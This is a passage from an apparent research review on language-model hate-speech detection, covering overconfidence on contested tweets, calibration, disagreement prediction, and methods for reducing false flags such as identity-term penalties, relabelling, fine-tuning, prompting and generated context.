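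The ceiling also helps explain why larger models gained so little on these tweets, because it limits how much a better model can improve accuracy. Llama 3 70B was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version on unanimous tweets, but only 2.8 points more accurate on 3-to-2 tweets.

The study also found that the models tended to label ambiguous tweets as offensive. It reports an average accuracy of 45.8% on tweets that only two of the five annotators had called offensive, so on average the models flagged more than half of them. The accuracy and F1 scores for all 12 models imply a lower average, about 38%, so the published figure may cover only some of the models.

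This tendency varied a lot between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 83% of the tweets on which annotators split 3 to 2, whereas GPT-4o flagged 48%, close to the 45% that the majority called offensive. GPT-4o therefore made about as many false positives as false negatives on these tweets. A false positive here is a milder error than flagging "I am a gay man", since two of the five annotators agreed with the model.

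Measured against simply flagging every tweet as offensive, four of the models did about as well on contested tweets that contained sarcasm as on contested tweets overall. Their average F1 was lower on the sarcastic tweets (0.55) than on all contested tweets (0.68) or those with swearing (0.84). But F1 rises with the share of tweets that are offensive, which was only 31% for the sarcastic tweets and 71% for those with swearing. Flagging everything would have scored 0.47 on the sarcastic tweets, 0.60 overall and 0.83 on those with swearing, so the models barely beat that baseline where there was swearing.

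### What the confidence error means

To estimate confidence, Lu and colleagues ran 11 of the models five times on each tweet, at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. (They left out o1-preview because its temperature was fixed.) If a model answered "offensive" in four runs out of five, its score was 0.8. They then calculated the mean squared difference between this score and the share of annotators who had said "offensive".

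For GPT-4o, the error rose from 0.05 on unanimous tweets to 0.19 on 3-to-2 tweets. To interpret the second number, consider a model that gives the same answer in all five runs. If it sides with the three annotators, the squared difference is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If it sides with the two, the difference is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. With accuracy $a$, the average error is

$$0.16a + 0.36(1-a) = 0.36 - 0.2a$$

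which is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time. A model that always reported 0.5 would score 0.01. The same calculation works for the other votes:

| | 5–0 votes | 4–1 votes | 3–2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's error | 0.051 | 0.127 | 0.193 |
| The same accuracy with complete certainty | 0.060 | 0.156 | 0.240 |
| Always reporting 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 |

The error of a completely certain model would also rise, so the rise from 0.05 to 0.19 is not by itself evidence of overconfidence. GPT-4o's near-complete certainty on the 3-to-2 tweets is better evidence. Its error implies that it gave the same label all five times for roughly 70–80% of them. The average model was even closer to complete certainty. Its error was about 0.22, and a completely certain model with the same accuracy would have an error of 0.25.

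When five people split 3 to 2, only four of the ten possible pairs of answers agree. But two runs of the same model on these tweets agreed almost nine times in ten (Cohen's κ above 0.75).

The team also report that the correlation between the models' scores and the annotators' shares fell from above 0.7 on unanimous tweets to below 0.3 on 3-to-2 tweets. This adds little because the annotators' share on 3-to-2 tweets can only be 0.4 or 0.6, so the correlation there mostly measures whether the model picked the majority's side, as accuracy does.

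### Is a stable answer a confident one?

There is a fair objection to this method, which is that it measures how stable an answer is rather than how strongly the model's output supports it. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most probable label, even if the probability is 51%. At temperature $T$, a label with an original probability of $q$ appears with probability

$$q_T = \frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T} + (1-q)^{1/T}}$$

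If $q$ is 60%, the label appears 100%, 84%, 69%, 63% and 60% of the time at the five temperatures, an average of 75%. So the method would overstate the confidence of a model whose token probabilities exactly matched a 60/40 split.

This exaggeration is too small to explain the results. A model with $q$ at 60% would give five identical labels only 22% of the time, far less often than GPT-4o did. On most contested tweets, GPT-4o's token probabilities must have been much more lopsided than the annotators' votes.

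A token probability measures how likely the model is to produce a label, not how many people would agree with it. People can be sure that a joke is offensive and still know that half the audience would disagree. A model might likewise always answer "offensive" but, if asked, estimate sensibly what share of people would agree. Lu and colleagues didn't ask for such an estimate, and they leave methods based on token probabilities to future work. In the 2024 study of implicit hate, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between runs did.

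### Can a model learn from contested examples?

Lu and colleagues also tested whether adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt would help. Each example was a pair of labelled tweets, one offensive and one harmless, drawn from one or more levels of agreement. Overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 80.9% and 83.9%, depending on the examples. On 3-to-2 tweets, accuracy also rose slightly, but confidence error increased with every choice of examples, from 0.192 to between 0.198 and 0.211. The examples seem to have made GPT-4o's answers more consistent without making it more sensitive to disagreement.

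Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on 3-to-2 tweets rose from 57% to 60–64%, and its error fell to between 0.18 and 0.20. The paper gives a starting error of 0.239, but that is the figure for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The 72B model's error was 0.236 on the full dataset, so the improvement is still clear.

The team then fine-tuned two small models on 1,800 tweets from each level of agreement, using the majority labels. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

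| Training tweets | Accuracy, all tweets | Accuracy, 3–2 votes | Confidence error, 3–2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 54% | 0.229 |
| 5–0 votes | 76% | 58% | 0.237 |
| 4–1 votes | 77% | 60% | 0.229 |
| 3–2 votes | 74% | 56% | 0.167 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 votes | 83% | 62% | 0.198 |
| All three levels | 84% | 64% | 0.215 |

Training only on tweets that split annotators 3 to 2 reduced the confidence error most, probably because similar tweets in that set have opposite labels, which makes a model less certain. But it barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, whose error on those tweets fell from 0.238 to 0.224.

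The mixed training sets gave the best accuracy, but they also seem to have contained two or three times as many tweets, so the gain may come from the extra data. Comparing only the sets that combine two levels of agreement avoids this problem. For Llama, combining 4-to-1 and 3-to-2 tweets gave higher overall accuracy than combining either with unanimous tweets. For Qwen2.5-7B, all three combinations were about 82% accurate. The evidence that contested examples help is therefore stronger for confidence than for accuracy, and it isn't consistent between models.

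None of this training helped much with implicit hate. On Latent Hatred, Llama's accuracy was 58.9% before fine-tuning and between 59.1% and 59.4% afterwards. The model trained on 4-to-1 tweets did best, but its lead over the other fine-tuned models was at most 0.3 points, which is too small to support the paper's claim that moderately contested examples generalise best.

### Using the vote itself as the target

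All of that training used majority labels, so a 3-to-2 tweet and a unanimous one gave the model the same answer to learn. Soft labels keep the difference. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, train a model to produce a label, an explanation and a confidence between 50% and 100%. The training data cover sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. In the first stage, a label counts for more when annotators agreed on it, so the label of a unanimous text has about five times the weight of a 3-to-2 label. In the second stage, the model earns a reward for matching the vote:

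$$R = 1 - |p_m - p_h|$$

Here $p_h$ is the share of annotators who chose the positive class, such as "offensive", and $p_m$ is the probability implied by the model's label and confidence. For a tweet that three of five annotators called offensive, "offensive, 60%" scores 1 and "offensive, 100%" scores 0.6. "Harmless, 55%" implies a 45% probability of offensiveness and scores 0.85. A low-confidence answer that sides with the minority therefore scores higher here than a fully confident answer that sides with the majority, which makes sense if the goal is to match the share of annotators. Another part of the reward depends on whether the explanation identifies what people might disagree about.

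The researchers report that this method preserved accuracy, reduced overconfidence on borderline texts and brought confidence closer to the annotators' votes. A weakness is that the reward uses the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a small panel's vote. If 90% of people would call a certain kind of tweet offensive, 59% of five-person panels will do so unanimously, and a model maximises its average reward by answering 100%, whereas a squared difference would favour 90%.

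*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses posts from HateXplain to compare training on majority votes, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately. None of the three approaches recovered accuracy on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, and only calibration improved. Annotators in that dataset had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. When two annotators chose different labels for a boundary post, their highlighted words overlapped substantially in 73% of pairs, so they had mostly noticed the same things but drawn the line in different places.

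The paper concludes that an uncertain, inaccurate model isn't a solution. That is true if the model has to decide alone, but if disagreement among annotators limits accuracy, flagging uncertain labels may be the most a model can do.

### Asking a model to predict the vote

Ni's team tested whether models can predict disagreement when asked directly. Their data included the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains posts from the social network Gab, and datasets on emotion and on the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They gave each model the annotators' guidelines, then either asked what share of annotators would choose a label or asked ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers.

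In 120 paired comparisons, stating the share matched the annotators' shares better than counting repeated answers 92.5% of the time on random samples, and 98.3% of the time on texts where annotators were closely divided. Counting repeated answers was better for predicting the majority label. These results support the objection to measuring confidence by agreement between runs, because the same models' stated shares contained some information about disagreement that was missing from their repeated labels.

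The team also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. On texts where people were closely divided, the reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. But asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions on these texts in 70% of comparisons. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped.

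The results for hate speech are more mixed than these totals suggest. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators who labelled a Gab post hateful. The figures for prompted models are averages over five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Random posts | Closely divided posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, direct answer | 0.229 | 0.233 |
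| Ordinary model, step by step | 0.203 | 0.207 |
| Reasoning model | 0.177 | 0.222 |
| Encoder trained on annotators' shares (DeBERTa) | 0.115 | 0.256 |

On random posts, the reasoning models did best of the prompted models. On posts where people were closely divided, they did worse than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, but slightly better than ordinary models that answered directly. So the evidence that reasoning training makes models worse at predicting disagreement is weaker for hate speech than it is overall.

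None of the methods did well on the closely divided posts. The minority's share of the vote on these posts was always between a third and a half, so a program that answered 50% every time would have had an average gap of at most 0.167. The best prompted model had a gap of 0.170. That program would do badly on ordinary posts, though, and the models could partly tell contested posts from clear ones. On random Gab posts, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged 0.36–0.37 for models prompted without examples and reached 0.55 for the trained encoder.

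To look for an explanation, the researchers read 40 texts on which DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on problems with a single correct answer makes a model less likely to consider several. But the evidence is a small sample of written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

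### Is overconfidence specific to hate speech?

Models are also overconfident on questions with factual answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on science questions, reading comprehension, logic problems and other tasks. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy was 79%.

The gap between stated confidence and true probability depended on difficulty. In one task, models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, then stated how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average when the true probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81% when it was 92%. Their confidence rose too little as the questions got easier, so they were overconfident on hard questions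 and underconfident on easy ones. The stated confidences in the 2024 study of implicit hate had a similar problem, since they stayed in about the same range on easy and hard datasets.

On this task, the correlation between a model's confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. This is consistent with Ni's results, because a model can get better at estimating whether its answer is right while remaining poor at predicting how many people would accept that answer.

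In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) looked for causes of overconfidence by comparing six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. On multiple-choice questions, instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13 points. Using the chat format added almost 3 more points to ECE.

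They then showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The conversation presented the answer as either the model's own or the user's. The models' stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 had a gap of 11 points. A hate detector that gives a label and then a confidence is also judging its own answer, so its confidence could be inflated too. However, the researchers tested only objective questions and say that subjective tasks remain an open question.

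One suggested fix is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This lowered calibration error, but it may not help a moderator find mistakes. The multiple-choice test asked about all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would tend to reduce the error. The confidences for right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily.

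### Disagreement between models

A single model's confidence may be a poor sign of ambiguity, but several models together can provide a better one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The three researchers and thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts using the same written instructions.

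The models' labels differed from people's mainly on texts that people also labeled differently from one another. In the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, the models matched a coder's label about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they didn't. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since no model can reliably match one person's label on a text that people disagree about.

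The comparison between models is stronger evidence because it doesn't treat any human label as correct. If $p_i$ is the share of models that give text $i$ a positive label, the measure of disagreement is

$$2p_i(1-p_i)$$

which is the chance that two models drawn at random, with replacement, give different labels. In the same seven tasks, it averaged 0.075 when the coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. In the other seven tasks, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. The models were still more united than the people, because a 2-to-1 split among three coders scores 0.444.

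Running one model repeatedly was less informative. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on each text at a temperature of 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the coders and on 11% of the others. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B also changed their labels significantly more often on divisive texts, but the other four did not. One of those four, Gemma 3 27B, changed its label on only 2% of the divisive texts.

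These tasks covered subjects such as taxes, gun control and negative campaigning rather than hate speech, but Lu's team found the same pattern in offensive tweets. Agreement between pairs of models was generally above a κ of 0.6 on tweets that annotators labeled unanimously. It was often below 0.4 on tweets that split annotators 3 to 2, with a low of 0.28 between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

That figure is low because the two models flagged tweets at very different rates. GPT-4o flagged 48% of the 3-to-2 tweets and Gemini flagged 83%, so their κ could not have been higher than about 0.32, even if Gemini had flagged every tweet that GPT-4o did. The two models therefore largely agreed about which tweets were worse, but Gemini had a lower threshold. Their disagreement is still useful, because a tweet that a strict model flags and a lenient one passes is likely to be borderline, much like the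 posts on which HateXplain's annotators noticed the same words but chose different labels.

Some human disagreement also comes from unclear instructions. When Nakamura's team rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the coders rose from an α of about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed with the coders more often. A platform whose models disagree on many posts may therefore need a clearer policy as well as more reviewers.

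*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found only a partial match between the spread of models' labels and human disagreement. Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to how clear the text is. All four models in the identity-swap study shared 26 errors, which comparing their labels would not have revealed.

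## Which methods reduce false flags, and what do they cost?

A detector can always make fewer false flags by flagging less, so a lower false-positive rate isn't necessarily an improvement. It also matters how much more hate the detector misses. Suppose that a change to a detector lowers its false-positive rate from $f_1$ to $f_2$ and its recall from $r_1$ to $r_2$. If a share π of messages are hostile, then for each extra hostile message the detector misses, the number of false flags it avoids is

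$$\frac{(1-\pi)(f_1-f_2)}{\pi\,(r_1-r_2)}$$

A method might lower a detector's false-positive rate from 20% to 15% but also lower its recall from 90% to 80%. On a balanced test set, the detector would avoid one false flag for every two additional hostile messages it missed, and F1 would drop from 0.86 to 0.82. If 2% of messages were hostile, it would avoid about 25 false flags for each additional miss. At 0.7%, the average share in Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter sample, it would avoid 71. A method that lowers F1 on a balanced benchmark may therefore still suit a platform, depending on how much worse a missed attack is than a false flag.

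Raising the flagging threshold also reduces false flags but misses more hostile posts, and it requires no new development. A new method is better only if it produces fewer false flags at the same recall. Few of the studies below make this comparison, and some report only F1, which combines false flags and misses into one score.

### Penalising a change of score

Dixon's team tried to fix false flags by adding harmless comments to the training data. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues looked for ways to make a classifier give the same score whichever group a comment names. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

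They compared three methods. The first replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier knows that a comment names a group but not which one. The second adds copies of the training comments with the terms swapped and the labels unchanged. The third, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x),y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\bigl|g(x)-g(x')\bigr|$$

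Here $J$ is the ordinary loss for comment $x$ with label $y$, $x'$ is a copy of the comment with a different identity term, $g$ is the logit (the logarithm of the odds of toxicity), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two sentences above have logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so with λ at 1 the difference adds 7.8 to the loss, twice the ordinary loss for giving a harmless sentence a 98% score.

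The team trained each version ten times on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms for the swaps and holding back 12 others. The last two columns show how much the score of a short harmless comment from another forum changed, on average, when they swapped its identity term:

| Training | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | "Some people are Muslim" | Average change, training terms | Average change, held-back terms |
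|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Swapped copies | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The placeholder passes an identity-swap test perfectly, but at a threshold of 50% it flags all three sentences, including two that the ordinary classifier let through. Equal treatment therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false flags, though the penalty achieved both on these examples. None of the methods helped much with terms missing from the training list, so someone would have to keep that list up to date.

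Among comments that contained one of the training terms, the methods that shrank the gap recognised more of the harmless comments but fewer of the toxic ones. With λ at 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. This loss in detection is easy to overlook because AUROC for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. That figure covers all comments, whether or not they name a group.

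Some of those misses follow from the goal of scoring comments alike when only the identity term differs. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a classifier that scores them alike will get one wrong. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 missed comments were of this kind, so most of the misses have some other cause.

Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where swapping identity terms rarely changes the correct label. This restriction made little difference. The classifier had learned nearly the same internal representation for every identity term, and it used that representation in toxic comments too.

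### Why not delete the group's name?

Deleting identity terms is simpler than any of these methods, but the identity term is often what makes a sentence an attack. For example, "I would never rent to a Muslim" is hostile and "I would never rent to a smoker" isn't, but the two are identical without the last word.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, measured this cost and proposed an alternative. They trained BERT on the Gab Hate Corpus. One of its false flags was a *New York Times* sentence saying that "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". Their method estimates how much a word contributes to the hate score by itself. It hides the word, sees how far the score falls, and averages the result over many versions of the sentence in which a language model has rewritten the neighbouring words.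 If φ(w) is that average for word $w$, and $S$ is a list of 25 group names and related words, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because φ averages over different neighbours, the penalty discourages the classifier from treating "black" as hateful in general. It can still learn that "black" is part of an attack when certain other words surround it.

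The team tested the result on Gab posts and on 12,500 news articles containing the listed words, which they assumed to be free of hate apart from quotations. The Gab false-positive rates below are approximate, since they come from average precision and recall over ten training runs:

| Method | Recall, Gab | False-positive rate, Gab | False-positive rate, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67% | 9% | 22% |
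| Listed words deleted | 60% | 9% | 10% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69% | 9% | 17% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69% | 12% | 10% |

The strong penalty cut false flags on news by more than half without reducing recall. Deletion cut them by the same amount but lowered recall by about 7 points. No method reduced false flags on Gab itself, and the strong penalty seems to have increased them. A platform whose harmless posts look more like Gab than like the *New York Times* might not benefit from any of these methods.

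Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, only partly replicated the original results. When they reran the code, the weak penalty lowered the Gab classifier's false-positive rate on news from about 30% to 25%, a change smaller than the variation between runs. Deletion lowered it to 16% and reduced recall by less than 2 points. For a classifier trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty reduced false flags on news from 8% to 5% in the original study, but false flags rose slightly in the replication.

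Purohit and colleagues also tested the penalty on a Twitter dataset that the original study hadn't used, where it raised precision from 49% to 81% and slightly raised recall. The method can evidently work well, but its effect varies too much between datasets to assume that it will.

### Correcting the labels

If annotators have mislabelled harmless tweets as toxic, a penalty on certain words doesn't correct the labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic debiasing with changing the labels, using 86,000 tweets and a RoBERTa classifier.

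One debiasing method trains the classifier alongside a limited model that sees only the suspect features, such as swear words or the probability that a tweet is in African American English. Because the limited model already captures what those features predict, training pushes the classifier to use other evidence. The researchers discard the limited model after training. Another method keeps only the third of the training tweets that are hardest for a classifier, on the theory that it can label easy examples from a single word.

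The limited-model method cut false positives among harmless tweets with swear words from 65% to 45%, but it also lowered F1 on all tweets from 0.923 to 0.869. For harmless tweets with slurs and similar terms, the false positive rate fell from 86% to 71%. Those percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 14 such tweets, so the drop may represent only two tweets.

Dialect was harder. To relabel the data, the researchers had GPT-3 rewrite tweets in African American English as "white-aligned" English. If a tweet carried a toxic label but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This affected 954 of 8,260 tweets. The last two columns below show how often each classifier flagged a separate sample of tweets whose authors had reported their race:

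| Training | False-positive rate, African American English | F1, all tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 0.923 | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| With a limited dialect model | 16.1% | 0.923 | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 0.926 | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 0.916 | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Relabelling reduced false positives the most, and it was the only one of these methods that clearly narrowed the gap between authors, from 5.4 points to 3.7. The drop in F1 is hard to interpret because the test labels contain the same mistakes, so a classifier that correctly leaves a mislabelled tweet unflagged is scored as wrong.

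The rewriting also changed more than dialect. In one published example, GPT-3 turned "if you fuck with this" into "if you like this", so part of the gain may come from tolerating swear words. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84% on average. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice and recommend annotators who speak the dialect. The experiment still supports their main conclusion that fixing the data can do more than debiasing a classifier trained on bad labels.

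Whatever the training method, word lists also can't help with false positives that contain no listed term. Wang and colleagues found that roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive term.

### Fine-tuning newer models

Recent work trains general language models to explain their labels. In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) target what they call "over-fairness", which means flagging harmless text as biased. They first used sociological research to write rules that require a model to analyse a sentence's structure, then its intention and attitude, before deciding whether it meets the criteria for bias.

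A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote worked answers that followed these rules, and a 14-billion-parameter model was then trained on them. In a second stage, the smaller model answered each question eight times. The researchers paired answers that reached the right label with answers that reached the wrong one, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the correct answers more likely relative to the incorrect ones.

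Each cell below gives accuracy followed by the paper's over-fairness score, which it defines only as the ratio of wrong positive predictions:

| Model | SBIC | Gab | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% / 40% | 62% / 16% | 67% / 10% |
| GPT-4o with the rules | 81% / 6% | 71% / 17% | 68% / 8% |
| 32B reasoning model | 52% / 46% | 47% / 27% | 70% / 9% |
| 32B reasoning model with the rules | 94% / 0% | 68% / 11% | 71% / 14% |
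| BiasGuard (14B) | 74% / 13% | 71% / 13% | 73% / 8% |

On SBIC, BiasGuard made far fewer false flags than GPT-4o, a larger model, did without the rules. Putting the rules in GPT-4o's prompt worked even better and needs no training. On Gab, BiasGuard was more accurate than GPT-4o with the rules but made slightly more false flags. ToxiGen is a weaker test because BiasGuard was trained on part of it.

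The rules' effects also varied by dataset. On SBIC, they removed most of GPT-4o's false flags, but if the over-fairness score is a share of all texts, the accuracy figures imply that missed bias rose from about 2% of texts to 14%. On Gab, false flags stayed the same and accuracy rose by 9 points, so the rules must have reduced missed bias.

The 40% for GPT-4o on SBIC is surprisingly high, given that Wang's team found that the same model wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless SBIC comments without offensive terms. The two tests used different comments and questions, and "biased" is a broader category than "toxic". The large gain from the rules may partly reflect a poor starting prompt.

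Evidence on DPO from other studies is mixed. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) had a model write an explanation for every possible label of each post, then used DPO to favour the explanations for the correct label. With 256 labelled examples of each of HateXplain's three classes, this raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, from 0.58 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. A related technique that doesn't compare answers in pairs lowered the score on Latent Hatred. *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found no gain from DPO over ordinary fine-tuning. The same Llama model scored 0.684 with DPO and 0.695 with ordinary fine-tuning. The tasks and training sets differ, so these results don't contradict each other. Neither study shows what happened to false positives.

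The same gap affects *PersonaHate* (2026), which fine-tunes existing detectors on texts that language models wrote in the voices of invented personas. Average F1 rose by 0.5 to 4.3 points for all four encoders tested. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of HateCheck-style tests for Southeast Asian languages, addresses false flags more directly. Fine-tuning on social media posts raised precision for every model, which its researchers interpret as fewer false positives, but performance fell in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. Precision can rise simply because a model flags less text, which may also explain the drop in performance.

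In earlier experiments on contested tweets, fine-tuning for disagreement changed models' confidence more reliably than their accuracy. Models trained by any method may also need retraining as the text changes. Becker and colleagues found that detectors did significantly worse on texts written by newer models such as GPT-4 than on texts written by GPT-3.5.

### Definitions, examples and reasoning in the prompt

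A prompt is much easier to change than a model, but the effects are less predictable. Adding HateCheck's definition to a prompt didn't close the gap in missed hate against women, and it made one model miss more hate against immigrants. Melis and colleagues built their definitions from fixed blocks of text, so two prompts differed only in the element they were testing. More detailed definitions helped with subtle cases such as implicit hate, though not consistently across models.

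Defining what doesn't count as hate speech may matter more than defining what does. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Llama-2-7B had a strong bias towards answering "hate speech". A definition of hate speech barely changed its F1, but defining both hate speech and non-hate speech raised F1 by about 7% on average. This fits the counter-speech experiment, where telling GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language isn't hateful reduced false flags.

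Worked examples can help a lot or make results worse. Four examples with explanations greatly reduced LLaMA-2's false flags on reclaimed slurs but lowered recall somewhat. In the Llama-2-7B study, adding 4, 8 or 16 examples made little difference. When Nghiem and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples from HateXplain, its macro F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.29, and results varied widely with the examples drawn. HateXplain requires separating hateful posts from merely offensive ones, and a few random examples may misrepresent where the annotators drew that line.

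Step-by-step reasoning isn't enough by itself either, since it also gives a model more opportunity to find hidden meanings that aren't there. The 32-billion-parameter model in the *BiasGuard* tests reasons before answering, yet without the rules it produced more false flags than GPT-4o on SBIC and Gab. Adding the rules cut its false-flag score from 46% to 0% on SBIC and from 27% to 11% on Gab, but raised it on ToxiGen. In the irony test described earlier, asking a GPT model to reason step by step made it label more sincere tweets as ironic.

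### Supplying the missing background

Many implicit messages depend on facts outside the text. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* tests whether a language model can supply them. The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each tweet in the Latent Hatred dataset and asked for a short factual paragraph explaining names, events and any implied meaning or sarcasm. The prompt didn't mention hate speech. An encoder then converted the tweet and the paragraph into lists of numbers, which a small neural network used to decide whether the tweet was hateful.

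These are the averages over ten runs:

| Input to the classifier | Macro F1 | F1, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Tweet plus entries from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Tweet and generated background, encoded separately | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Tweet and generated background, encoded as one text | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Tweet rewritten to include the background | 0.71 | 0.63 |
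| Gemini labels the tweet directly | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Generated background improves results by 3 points over the tweet alone, but by only 1 point over background from the older database. How the classifier receives the background matters about as much as whether it receives any. The generated paragraphs averaged 78 tokens and the tweets 17, so the background can outweigh the tweet when the two are combined into one text.

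Even the best version introduced new errors of both kinds. It wrongly flagged 187 harmless tweets (about 7% of the harmless tweets in the test set) that the classifier had passed when given only the tweet. It also missed 158 hateful tweets (roughly 10% of the hateful ones) that the tweet-only version had caught. It presumably corrected more errors than it introduced, since the overall scores rose.

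One of the new false flags was a tweet warning people what becoming a "groyper" does to their lives. Background text from Gemini described groypers as a far-right, white nationalist movement, and the classifier then flagged the warning. This resembles the original problem with identity terms, except that the loaded words now come from the background text. The classifier also stopped catching "yes kill all christians" once a calm paragraph about Christianity accompanied it.

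The background Gemini generates isn't always neutral, either. For a tweet about the "white race", it included the claim that such rhetoric is often used to incite violence. Some of the classifier's improvement may therefore come from judgments about a tweet, not just facts about it.

Real conversations might be a better source of context than generated text, but the evidence for them is also mixed. The same paper describes an earlier study by Menini and colleagues, in which annotators relabeled tweets after seeing the surrounding conversation, and the share they called abusive fell from 18% to 10%. But a classifier performed worse when the researchers added those conversations to its input. Context seems to help people avoid false flags more than it helps classifiers.

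### Routing messages by difficulty

If background helps some messages and harms others, a detector could use it selectively. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, built a framework called FAID that first decides what kind of information a message requires. A small BERT model, trained on five examples of each kind, sorts messages into three categories:

- Shallow messages have a meaning that is clear from the words, whether hateful or harmless.
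- Targeted messages hint at a particular person, event or group. The paper's example is "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which may allude to enslaved people thrown overboard.
- Context-dependent messages could mean different things in different situations, such as calling someone "brave" for wearing an outfit.

For a shallow message, another small BERT model chooses the label at once, in about 0.03 seconds.

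A large language model explains each targeted message, without any hint about whether the message is hateful. A BERT model trained on a few labelled examples reads each message with its explanation and provisionally labels all the unlabelled test messages. FAID splits those messages into parts and trains a chain of models, one on each part. Each model then labels the parts it didn't train on. FAID trains a final model on the messages where all the models agree, then uses it to label the whole set.

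For context-dependent messages, FAID has a large language model follow a written "playbook" of advice on inferring missing context. It develops the playbook from ten labelled examples. One copy of the model labels an example and cites the advice it used, a second criticises the reasoning, a third drafts a revision to the playbook, and a fourth removes changes that fit only that example. The cycle repeats until the first copy labels the example correctly or reaches a limit.

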